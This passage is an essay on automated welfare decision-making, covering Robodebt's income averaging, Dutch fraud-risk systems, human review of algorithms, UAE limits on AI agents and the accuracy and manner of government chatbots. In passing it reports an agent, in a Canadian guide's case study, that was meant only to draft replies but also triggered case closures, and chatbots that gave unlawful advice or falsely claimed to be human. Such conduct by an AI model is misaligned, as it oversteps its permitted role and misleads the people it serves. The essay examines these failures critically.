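Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, failed on this point. The Department of Human Services took the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office, spread them evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what people had declared while on benefit. If the averaged income was higher than the declared income and the person did not explain the difference, the department raised a debt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

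The scheme did not need any machine learning, since its central operation was a division. A simplified example with an invented student shows how this produced a debt:

1. He works for 13 fortnights at A$1,500 each, A$19,500 in all, and claims nothing.
2. He then stops work to study. For the other 13 fortnights of the year he receives a benefit and truthfully declares no earnings.
3. His employer has reported one total for the whole year. Spread over 26 fortnights, it comes to A$750 in each.
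4. Suppose recipients may earn A$150 a fortnight and lose 60 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. On A$750, the reduction is 0.6 × (750 − 150), or A$360.
5. The student had no reduction, so each of his 13 payments appears to be A$360 too high, and he gets a bill for A$4,680.

His true debt is zero, but the department would demand A$5,148, including the 10 per cent penalty that it added to such debts and called a "recovery fee".

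Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case made the government concede that the method was unlawful, was in a similar position. She had worked full-time for the first half of the tax year and claimed a student benefit for the second. Averaging is harmless for people who earn the same every fortnight, but the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the later inquiry, reports on Austaxpolicy that few recipients with earnings had stable incomes over the year. The share was less than 3 per cent for youth payments, around 5 per cent for unemployment and student benefits, and between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments.

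Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. If someone on benefit all year earns A$300 every second fortnight and hides it, she should have received A$90 less in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$1,170 less over the year. Her average income is A$150 a fortnight, which is exactly the allowance, so the formula shows no overpayment. So even an official who cared only about recovering money had reason to want a better method.

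The law based entitlement on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. Under the declarations that accompanied the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a debt was invalid if the government had relied solely on averaging and had no other evidence that the person probably earned a constant income. So a department may still use an average for someone whose contract shows a fixed salary, but it may not treat the average as proof that the salary was fixed.

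Attending to the individual case also means noticing needs that the standard form leaves out. In its 2010 decision, the German Federal Constitutional Court ordered the legislature to provide for people with recurring, unavoidable special needs. Raising the standard rate would not have been enough, because no standard rate fits someone with an unusual and expensive illness.

In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement about how many hours of home care disabled people needed with an algorithm. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, two former officials, reported in April 2026 that people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and quadriplegia in Arkansas and Idaho had faced cuts of 20 to 50 per cent. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that one assessor had recorded a man as having no foot problems because his foot had been amputated. Programmers had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds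 of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. In 2017, Arkansas's supreme court upheld an order protecting the people who had sued because the state had probably not given proper public notice of the change, so the judges did not have to decide whether the algorithm was fair.

### Who has to prove what

Before Robodebt, the department's officers reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year. They looked for an innocent explanation, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 notices a *week* and expected recipients to disprove the figures.

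The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, described the consequences in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). People had to document earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months and some employers had closed. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer read, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process.

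The department's argument was that recipients must report their income, know where they worked, and had an opportunity to correct the record. An agency could hardly recover any overpayment if people could prevent recovery by not replying. This would justify pressing someone for information, and perhaps penalizing her for refusing to cooperate, but it doesn't make her silence evidence of what she earned, particularly when the department could have asked the employer and may have written to the wrong address. The Federal Court of Australia said in 2021 that a debt must have a proper basis in law before the state asserts or recovers it.

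Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a self-learning system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of fraud. They date this to 2021, the year the government resigned over the affair, but most of the accusations were made years earlier. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had used applicants' nationality in a model that marked applications as risky. Suspicion based on nationality fails the German test because it does not respond to something the person has chosen.

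The software was only part of the cause. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee described how the authorities made parents who could not account for a small part of a year's allowance repay all of it. Administrative judges accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. An unbiased model would have spread the repayments more evenly among families, but they would still have been ruinous.

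Even a good fraud model accuses many innocent people when fraud is rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and that the model catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of honest claimants:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| No fraud | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,750 people flagged, 4,950 (86 per cent) are wrongly marked as suspects. The vendor could still advertise that the model classifies almost 95 per cent of claimants correctly, though a model that never flagged anybody would manage 99 per cent. The share of innocent claimants flagged would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.8 per cent for even half of the flagged people to be guilty.

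The share of flagged people who are innocent also depends on how common fraud is, which politicians tend to exaggerate. If 10 per cent of claimants were fraudsters, the same model would flag 8,000 of them and 4,500 honest people, so most flags would be correct. The Royal Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud in Australia was minuscule.

An agency may still find the flags useful, since about 14 per cent of flagged people committed fraud, compared with only 1 per cent of all claimants. A flag is a reason to look at a file, and a discreet check of the records does little harm to an honest claimant. If the agency suspends payments as soon as the model raises a flag, it punishes more than six innocent people for each fraudster it catches.

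### Reasons and an effective challenge

The Commission found that nobody could work out how the department had calculated a Robodebt, because the notices did not explain it. Even people who did owe something could not find out how much or why. The student in the example could have spotted the error in a minute if his letter had said "we assumed that you earned A$750 in each of these fortnights". Staff had also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people into replying online.

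In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that even a correct decision looks arbitrary to people who cannot follow the reasons for it. Where explaining each decision is infeasible, he would accept substitutes such as published principles and a predictable second look, with short letters of reasons for serious decisions. Principles alone would not have helped the student, who needed to know which wages the department had counted in which fortnight. Abiri is concerned with whether people accept authority as rightful, which is a different question from whether they have been wronged, since a fluent explanation might persuade someone to accept a refusal that she ought to fight.

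The Dutch SyRI case concerned people who did not know that the government had flagged them as a fraud risk. SyRI combined data from many public bodies and gave investigators risk reports on people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed how the risk model worked, so the judges could not verify it, and the law did not require anyone to tell the people in the reports. The court did not rule on dignity, but it held that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life, even though an official still has to investigate before her benefits change.

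Giving people reasons for a decision does little good if a successful challenge doesn't change how later decisions are made. Some Robodebt recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which repeatedly held that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging other recipients' income until the Amato case. The tribunal did not publish its decisions, which made them easier to ignore. When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case without a ruling.

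People must therefore be able to challenge the rule behind a decision as well as the result. If a widow shows that an agency's software counted her late husband's salary, the agency should look for the same error in the cases of other widows, who may never complain. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-instance decisions, explaining in plain language how automation works, and giving independent experts access to the algorithms. It also advised the agency not to start or continue recovering a disputed debt unless a law expressly allows this.

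Progress has been mixed. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging was cited in one of the decisions, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that newer reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) claims that reviewers of some automated assessments in Australia can only order a new assessment by the same system.

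Compensation has also been difficult. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from 2021 and the earlier refunds, but the judge wrote that no amount of money could be adequate. The settlement includes relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt had materially contributed. Most people who repaid a false debt can take A$1,750 without submitting evidence. People the government falsely accused who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the accusation caused them a loss or another injury the law compensates. The accusation alone does not qualify them, although for many people it was the worst part.

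### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article is less specific about safeguards for decisions authorised by law, which include most decisions about benefits, and requires only "suitable measures" to protect people's rights. Parliaments can therefore allow the state to refuse benefits through a fully automated decision.

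In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for agencies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding an official who clicks a button. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only calculated a score and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning seems to apply to a public agency whose officials nearly always follow a fraud score. It is unclear how often they would have to depart from the score before they stopped drawing strongly on it.

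In February 2025 the same court ruled on what counts as an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit poorly. The judges held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula would not meet that requirement, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. In Salma's case, an agency could meet this standard by writing that it would have approved her claim without the salary in her husband's name.

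The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Builders of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Agencies must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. They might not cover a fixed formula like Robodebt's, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. If so, victims of such a formula would have to rely on ordinary administrative law.

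### Does a human reviewer help?

Most of these safeguards depend on an official reviewing the decision. In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They tend to defer to the algorithm or overrule it in the wrong cases. Green thought such policies could do harm by making a flawed system look safe and shifting the blame to a junior official. He argued that an agency should first have to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that its staff can oversee it.

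Later evidence mostly supports him. In an experiment the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Welfare officers may behave differently, because they apply a statute and usually have more documents than the participants did. But the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns federal staff that employees under work pressure may come to treat recommendations as decisions, and may lose the skills they need to notice a mistake.

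Robodebt is a less clear example of deference to automation than people sometimes suggest. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* notes that many people saw the flaws but did not challenge the system's output, and attributes this partly to a human dislike of uncertainty. The Royal Commission's findings also point to a more ordinary explanation, which is that ministers wanted savings and senior officials wanted to please them. Training caseworkers to distrust computers would not have helped much if their managers had already decided that the debts were real.

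The quality of human review can make a very large difference. In the fraud example, suppose an official investigates each of the 5,750 flagged files properly and clears nine out of ten innocent people. That still leaves 495 innocent people wrongly accused. If the official instead approved nine out of ten flags regardless of what the files contained, 4,455 innocent people would be wrongly accused. In either case, the agency could truthfully report that a human had reviewed every file.

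Proper review may also be affordable. At half an hour per file, the 5,750 files would take 2,875 hours, less than two years' work for one full-time official. Cutting that to three minutes would save the agency about a year and a half of one salary, but it would probably get the second kind of official.

An agency can test whether its reviewers are really checking the agent's work by mixing in files to which it already knows the answer and counting the errors they catch. The share of flags that reviewers overturn isn't enough, because a low share could mean that the model is very accurate or that nobody is reading the files. The Canadian guide also suggests having experts do some of the agent's tasks by hand and comparing the results. Reviewers need the power to investigate a case, not just approve a recommendation. Before Robodebt, the officers who handled income discrepancies could phone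 the recipient and question the employer.

### The UAE's limits on agents

Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh said the UAE's plan to hand half of government to AI agents was reckless. Ramos oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister for digital transformation. They argue that an agent can harm thousands of people before anybody notices, whereas a caseworker's mistake affects one. Because agents act in long sequences, the cause of a harm may be impossible to trace by the time the harm appears, and they say people then have to prove their innocence to a machine. Their examples include a widow whose pension stops because two databases conflict, and a migrant worker who loses his legal status because an agent could not read his employer's filings.

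They support this with the Dutch, Australian and Arkansas cases. None of those systems was an agent, and in each case people in authority chose or defended the harmful rule, so the cases are better evidence about governments that want quick savings than about agents. That evidence still counts against a government plan to assess ministers on how fast they adopt the technology.

In October 2026, Omar Sultan Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, told a panel in Dubai that no agent may take a decision that could affect a person's livelihood, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). Officials had mapped all government services and excluded about 30 per cent, where the risk of an error was higher than the government would tolerate. Every agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and "thoughts", and both humans and other agents audit it continuously.

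This rule would prevent the worst of the foreign failures if the government applies it as stated. The logs would also help auditors trace causes. Claimants would benefit too if they could see the entries about themselves, but Al Olama did not promise that.

The minister gave two reasons for the rule. The first was that nobody yet knows what the technology can do, which is why he said the rule applied "especially at this point". The second was that human life and livelihood have no dollar value, a view that resembles Kant's distinction between price and dignity. The first reason will weaken as agents improve, but the second will not. A government that relied mainly on the first might therefore drop the rule after a few years of good results.

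What counts as "livelihood" also matters. Al Olama gave passport renewal as an example of a low-risk task, and Mira's launch demonstration included work permits and residence permits for family members. Renewing a foreign worker's permit is routine when it is approved, but a refusal could make the worker lose his job and his home in the country. The mapping classifies whole services as suitable or unsuitable, but the danger often comes from one possible outcome of an otherwise harmless service.

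If the 50 per cent target and the 70 per cent of services that could tolerate some AI use are shares of the same total, agents will have to take over about five in every seven of those services within two years. Officials who fall behind the target may be tempted to read "livelihood" narrowly.

Other governments draw the line by the type of action. Under Canada's guide, accountable public servants make the final decisions in high-impact work, and a person confirms any action that changes a record unless its impact is demonstrably low and staff can easily reverse it. The Australian Government's standard for agentic AI calls for defined decision points and approvals, but also allows systems to run on their own while humans watch and intervene. That model seems too weak for benefits, because someone watching thousands of transactions will rarely notice one wrongful refusal. *Just AI Governance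 and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Na Young Ahn, 2026) proposes excluding any use that fails a minimum-rights test before comparing the rest on performance, and blocking every consequential action that nobody has authorised in advance. The proposal is conceptual, and Ahn reports no working system.

A sensible rule for most agencies would be to let an agent complete a transaction only when it gives the person what she asked for and staff can undo a mistake without hurting her. Under this rule, the agent could approve Salma's identity card but could not refuse it, or cut, suspend or reclaim a benefit.

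### A queue instead of a refusal

*AllotNet* (2026), by the technologist Mark Nowak, describes a model for deciding who gets humanitarian aid first. It applies a similar idea through one rule, which is that the system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. The rule is easy to understand, and an auditor can test it by searching the records for refusals without an official's name. It also directs officials' effort to the people who need it most. If an agency receives 10,000 claims and the system can safely approve 8,000, officials have far more time for the other 2,000.

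When aid money is limited, however, as it is in Nowak's setting, ranking households also decides which of them get help. If there is money for 1,000 households, the household in place 1,400 gets nothing, although the system never rejected it, and an official who reviews only the top 1,000 files never sees its case. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that ranked households by their mobile phone data and missed 53 per cent of the people it was supposed to reach. AllotNet does at least let officials set the weights and see how they affect each household's place, but Nowak has so far trained it only on synthetic data.

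Most income support is an entitlement, so the money doesn't run out in this way, but applicants can still run out of time. If Salma loses her flat while she waits for an official, she will take no comfort in knowing that the system left the decision to a person. People with unusual lives will tend to end up in the queue more often, because the software cannot settle their cases.

Some people never reach the queue, including those whose applications an agent does not file. A case study in the Canadian guide describes an agent that is meant only to draft replies but also triggers case closures, leaving clients with incomplete service. A rule that mentions only rejections would not cover this.

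Automatic approval carries a risk too. If the system wrongly grants Salma A$300 a month for a year, she may later have to repay A$3,600 that she has already spent on rent. The agency could reduce this risk by not reclaiming money when it made the mistake and she reported her circumstances honestly, though taxpayers would then bear the cost.

The rule therefore needs some additions before an agency can rely on it in a benefits system. It should cover suspensions, reductions, recoveries and applications that an agent declines to file, and the official who takes a case from the queue should have the time and authority to investigate it. It should also set a deadline. If no official has decided by then, the agency should provisionally pay at least the subsistence minimum, or continue the existing payment, until one does. Some people would receive money they were not entitled to, and the agency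 might not get it all back. But the agency would then bear most of the loss from a slow queue, and unlike Salma, it can hire more officials to shorten the queue.

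## Dignity in conversation with a public-service chatbot

Salma will probably type a question into a chat window before she reaches an official. Suppose she also gets a widow's pension, and one month it doesn't arrive. The pension office has recorded her husband's death, but the tax office's database still lists a salary in his name. Software compares the two offices' records every month, and it stopped the payment because they didn't match. Salma knows none of this and asks the government's chatbot where her money is.

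If the state owes her respect and a hearing, it seems the chatbot's reply must meet seven requirements that a good clerk would meet without a list.

| The reply should | Failing reply | Passing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Say that it comes from a machine | "Hi, I'm Noura from the pensions team." | "This is the pension office's automated assistant." |
| Not deceive her | "I've asked a colleague to ring you." (Nobody will ring.) | "This chat can't restart your pension. It can send a correction request to the tax office." |
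| Not make her repeat or prove what the state knows | "Please upload your husband's death certificate." | "We already have a record of your husband's death, so you don't need to prove it again." |
| Admit uncertainty | "Your pension will restart next month." | "I can't tell when payments will restart. The pension office decides that." |
| Avoid blame and humiliation | "You failed to keep your records up to date." | "The tax office still lists a salary for your husband. Nothing on file suggests that you caused this." |
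| Offer a human she can reach | "For further help, visit our website." | "A caseworker who can correct the record is free at 2 p.m. Shall I book a call? She will see what you have written here." |
| Use her language | "Disbursement is suspended pending reconciliation", in a language she reads badly | The same facts in everyday words, in the language she wrote in |

### What the chatbot can see

Most of the passing replies depend on access to Salma's records. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, has no such access and answers only from published guidance. It would have to tell her it cannot see her file, list common reasons why a pension stops, and send her to someone who can check it. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), some people in the pilots wanted an adviser with access to their information. The chatbot cannot yet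 connect them to one, though its developers are working on a handover inside the chat.

An agency that already holds someone's records has less excuse for asking her to send them again. If it can compare two databases to stop a payment, it can use them to spare a widow from sending in another death certificate. A fair rule would be that when an agency uses a record against someone, its chatbot can normally tell her about that record when she asks, with exceptions for fraud investigations.

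Privacy protections can make people repeat themselves. The journalist Kim (김) reports in *주민등록등본 등 AI로 신청부터 발급까지...연말부터 '대화형 민원서류 발급' 도입* that South Korea's AI Government24, a conversational search on the national services portal, masks personal data and deletes it as soon as a conversation ends. This is good protection, but someone who comes back the next day has to explain her situation again. A reference number would help, because the caseworker could then keep the record instead of the chatbot.

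Rules that require a machine to identify itself can leave gaps. The UAE Government's non-binding ethics guidelines allow an AI system to pass convincingly for a human only after notifying the person. But they apply only to systems that make or inform significant decisions, and they give a government chatbot that follows fixed rules and sends pre-written replies as an example of something that is not AI. A scripted "Noura" could therefore fall outside the guidelines, even though Salma would be just as mistaken about who was writing to her. She may want to know before she describes her debts, or before she spends ten minutes pleading with something that has no discretion.

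A notice at the start also doesn't prevent other kinds of deception. The false promise that a colleague will ring probably harms Salma more than the name Noura does, because she will wait by the phone.

### A courteous wrong answer

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with city rules. The launch announcement said it would provide "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages (THE CITY, 2024). Journalists then tested the bot, and *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (The Markup, 2024) reported that it said bosses could take workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants because of their source of income. The bot also got the minimum wage wrong and told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Because the journalists chose the questions, their tests show what kinds of errors the bot made but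 not how often it made them.

Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *New York City's AI chatbot*, that the city left the bot online. Officials improved some answers, appeared to narrow the questions it would take, and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. They had advertised the information as trustworthy and then left business owners to check it. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, about 22 months after the first report.

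Most of the people these answers could have hurt never used the chatbot. An employer who read that he could keep part of the tips had a pleasant conversation, but any loss would have fallen on his waiters.

Suppose Salma has 30 days to object to her pension being stopped, and that after this she must make a new claim, which pays nothing for the months before it. One chatbot answers, "Payment stopped. Records conflict. Object by 30 April," and adds a telephone number. The reply is cold, but she calls the number. If another chatbot instead offers condolences, calls the delay a routine check and assures her that payments will resume automatically, she is comforted and waits. If the pension is $900 a month and she waits four months before claiming again, she loses $3,600.

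A clerk's kindness often suggests that he has also paid attention, since both take effort, but a language model can offer condolences as easily before a wrong answer as before a right one. The reassurance also removes the user's reason to check the answer. She is unlikely to complain about a conversation that seemed to go well, so the agency may not learn of the mistake.

Curt replies have drawbacks too. A grieving woman might close the chat window before she reaches the telephone number. Researchers would need an experiment to find out how much tone changes what people do with a wrong answer. Ideally the reply would be both kind and correct, but an agency should score manner and accuracy separately in testing, because users can judge only the manner for themselves.

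### How accurate are the current systems?

GOV.UK Chat has the more informative published evaluation. In its first pilot, on the web, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people used it in an app for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions. Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot by hand and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions from the app. They also ran 99 usability tests with five timed tasks per participant. The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent at its earliest benchmark to 90 per cent, and that the chatbot now answers 88 per cent of questions within its scope.

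If the 90 per cent accuracy rate applies only to the questions the chatbot answers, then out of 100 suitable questions about 79 get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, and many "inaccurate" answers are merely incomplete. An incomplete answer can still do serious harm. If the chatbot told Salma how to correct the tax record but left out the deadline for objecting, she could miss the deadline even though everything it told her was true.

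The GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users when it added GOV.UK Chat in May 2026, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026). If a tenth of them asked one suitable question each, roughly 5,000 would get an answer below the standard. The developers assessed their own product, and an average across all topics doesn't show how well it answers questions about stopped pensions.

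In a follow-up survey of app users, 73 per cent found the chatbot useful and 64 per cent were satisfied. These figures deserve less weight because the app study lists only 45 survey responses, which fits the percentages (33 and 29 people out of 45). With so few responses, the true shares could easily be ten points higher or lower.

In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service concludes that a partial answer that admits its limits, or no answer, is better than a misleading one. This is the right priority for Salma too, provided that the chatbot gives a telephone number when it doesn't answer. This priority may be harder to test. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) has 22,066 questions and answers drawn from British government web pages, which should help compare models, but guidance pages cannot contain the reason a particular widow's payment stopped.

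South Korea's figures are much larger but less informative about accuracy. The interior ministry opened AI Government24 as a pilot on 9 March 2026. *12월부터 'AI정부24'로 대화형 민원서류 발급…"프롬프트 공격 대응도 강화"*, by Kim (김), reports from the ministry's briefing that the ministry had counted 28.48 million cumulative users and 30.46 million queries by 20 June. People applied for the recommended service after 11.58 million of the system's 21.10 million recommendations (54.9 per cent).

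The ministry treats this as a success, and for many people it probably was. But 93 per cent of queries were keywords, such as the name of a certificate, and 7 per cent were sentences. Someone who types the name of a document and then applies for it has used the chatbot as a search box, so her application doesn't prove that it understood her. Users averaged barely more than one query each, so back-and-forth conversations must have been rare. The ministry said the answers had caused no problems so far, but the briefing gave no accuracy rate.

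Children and teenagers used sentences in 10.8 per cent of their queries and people aged 60 or over in 8.7 per cent, so the conversational part matters most to groups who may not know the official terms. While waiting for an answer, 18.7 per cent of users left. Those who wanted something specific, such as a seal certificate or a land record, often gave up after six seconds, whereas GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer.

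According to Dong-Ilbo's *"이사할 때 필요한 서류 알려줘" 정부24, AI로 얼마나 편해졌을까* (2026), a reporter asked Government24's AI system about documents for a birth. The system first asked where the parent lived, which was sensible because local benefits differ. For Mapo, a district of Seoul, it listed two services but left out national benefits for newborns, such as the parental allowance. It advised the reporter to ask the responsible agency about anything else, but the quoted answer gave no name or number. A button meant to read answers aloud to older or visually impaired people produced a technical error message.

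Every answer in the Korean pilot carried a reliability grade and a warning that the system can make mistakes. The warning is true, but it is the same each time, so Salma can't use it to decide which sentence to check. She could use the grades for this if answers with low grades were in fact more likely to be wrong. The ministry has also designed the system not to answer when its confidence is too low.

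### Languages and dialects

A model's confidence may be a less reliable sign of its accuracy in some languages than in others. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares 25 models in English and 13 other languages. On test questions translated by people, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points relative to English, while confidence fell by only about 2.2. A chatbot that relied on confidence to decide when to warn users of possible errors would therefore warn speakers of other languages slightly less often than it should.

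The study also found that machine-translated test questions can overstate how well a chatbot works in other languages. When a language model translated the questions, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. To check this result, the researchers gave the models the same reading-comprehension questions in two translations. The models scored 94.1 per cent with the human translation and 97.7 per cent with the language model's, compared with 98.8 per cent in English. An agency that machine-translates its English test questions could conclude that its chatbot serves everyone equally well, when it has only shown that the chatbot copes with machine translations.

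Some gaps are far larger. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), Meta's Llama model checked claims with 80 per cent accuracy in English but 17.89 per cent in Romanian. Machine translation into English raised the Romanian score to 50.53 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen model improved less, from 34.21 to 42.63 per cent. Checking facts is a different task from explaining a pension, so these figures don't predict how well a government chatbot would perform. But because the loss was four points in one study and about 62 in another, an agency has to measure its own system in each language it offers.

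A fluent reply can also give information for the wrong country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) warns that a model may infer from a user's language where she lives, and then send her to agencies or procedures that don't apply. The paper treats harm to users as plausible but not yet directly measured. Foreign-language users of the South Korean labour ministry's AI advice service might be at risk. The service handled more than 117,000 consultations in 2025, and 6.8 per cent of them, or about 8,000, were in foreign languages, according to KBS World's *Dịch vụ tư vấn luật lao động bằng AI của Hàn Quốc*. Nearly half of those were in Russian. A Russian-speaking worker in Korea needs Korean law explained in Russian. Testers can check for this problem by asking the same question in several languages and comparing the rule, the office and the deadline in each reply.

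Chatbots need separate tests for dialects. Arabic speakers learn a formal written language at school and speak a local variety at home, and many type as they speak. Test questions based on official documents would contain almost none of these local varieties. In one encouraging example from the Korean ministry, a 70-year-old living alone misspelled the word for "benefits" and still got suggestions for care services and jobs, but ministries naturally publicise their successes. Testing with questions that people in different regions write in their own words, and publishing the results for each group, would provide better evidence.

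### Forms of address and local personas

Speaking someone's language also involves deciding how to address them. German has a formal and a familiar "you", Korean verb endings show respect, and many Arabic verbs change with the sex of the person addressed. A chatbot has to make these choices, and a wrong one may insult the person.

Copying a kind neighbour's manners is also risky. In many Arab communities people respectfully call a mother by her eldest son's name, so a neighbour might call Salma Umm Yusuf, "mother of Yusuf". A government chatbot that did this without Salma telling it her son's name would have taken the name from a family register, and the courtesy would remind her how much the state knows. The UAE Government usefully asks designers to document where the norms people apply to one another differ from those they apply to AI systems. A formal default that users can change will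 suit most services, with at most one short condolence before the facts about the money.

Some governments go further and give their systems a face. In July 2025 Digital Dubai, which promotes the emirate's online services, introduced the first member of a virtual Emirati family, a lifelike young girl in traditional dress who smiles at the camera while playing in a park. According to The National's *Dubai unveils first AI-generated 'Emirati family'*, she invited the public to choose her name from Dubai, Mira and Latifa, and a father, mother and brother were to follow. (The UAE's federal assistant is also called Mira, though there may be no connection.) The characters are brand ambassadors meant to make people aware of digital services.

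There is a good case for such a family. Much software comes from abroad and treats local names and customs as exceptions, and a familiar figure can show citizens that a service is meant for them. An older person who is uneasy about AI may find it easier to start using the service. The vote gave residents some say, but only over the character's name. Somebody else had already chosen its age, sex and clothes.

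Whether the persona is respectful depends partly on what it does for the user. Understanding Salma's dialect and getting the order of her names right would help her, but traditional dress would not make an answer clearer. The family becomes a stereotype if it is meant to represent everyone. Most Dubai residents are foreign nationals, and even an Emirati widow with two children would not recognise her household in a family with a father, mother, sister and brother. If the father explained business licences and the mother school lunches, the government would also be teaching a view of men's and women's roles.

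It is hard to choose dress for a chatbot character that suits everyone. In 2023 a Kuwaiti news outlet presented Fedha, a virtual newsreader with uncovered light-coloured hair, a black jacket and a white T-shirt. Part of the local public would probably see her appearance as a statement. An agency can avoid the problem by using its own name and logo instead of a character.

A persona misleads when people draw false conclusions from it. Nobody would mistake a small girl for a pensions officer, so she is arguably less likely to mislead than a lifelike man dressed as an official. But a persona that told Salma "as a mother, I understand" would claim an experience it has never had. The setting also matters. A smiling child is harmless in a film about a parking app, but beside the news that a pension had stopped, she would make it harder for Salma to be angry.

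### Nudges

A nudge presents a choice in a way that steers people without taking any option away. On nudging, the UAE Government's guidelines focus mainly on "affective" systems, which work with people's emotions. They recommend that nudging be opt-in and require explicit consent, and that children and other vulnerable people get extra protection.

The rule seems too strict for a simple benefits reminder. South Korea's Benefits Notifier tells people about support before they search for it, and the government planned to expand it to about 7,500 types of benefit by 2026, according to Digital Today. In Bucheon, benefit applications rose after automated calls about welfare programmes (Smart City Korea, 2026), though the calls may not have been the only cause. Suppose 1,000 widows are not receiving a heating allowance they qualify for, and one in ten has switched reminders on. The other 900 would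 get no reminder, and they probably include those who know least about what they could claim.

Defenders of the opt-in rule make the serious argument that a government allowed to steer people for their own good without asking will soon decide what is good for them. Reminders also require the government to search people's records, and a message about poverty relief can embarrass someone who shares a phone. But saying nothing steers people too, because it leads them away from money the law gives them and benefits the agency's budget.

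A reasonable compromise is to treat a single plain notice as information that needs no consent. The notice would state the benefit, the conditions and the deadline, keep sensitive details behind a login, and let the recipient stop further notices with one tap. The chatbot would need consent to send repeated messages, make emotional appeals, or use lines such as "nine out of ten of your neighbours have already applied".

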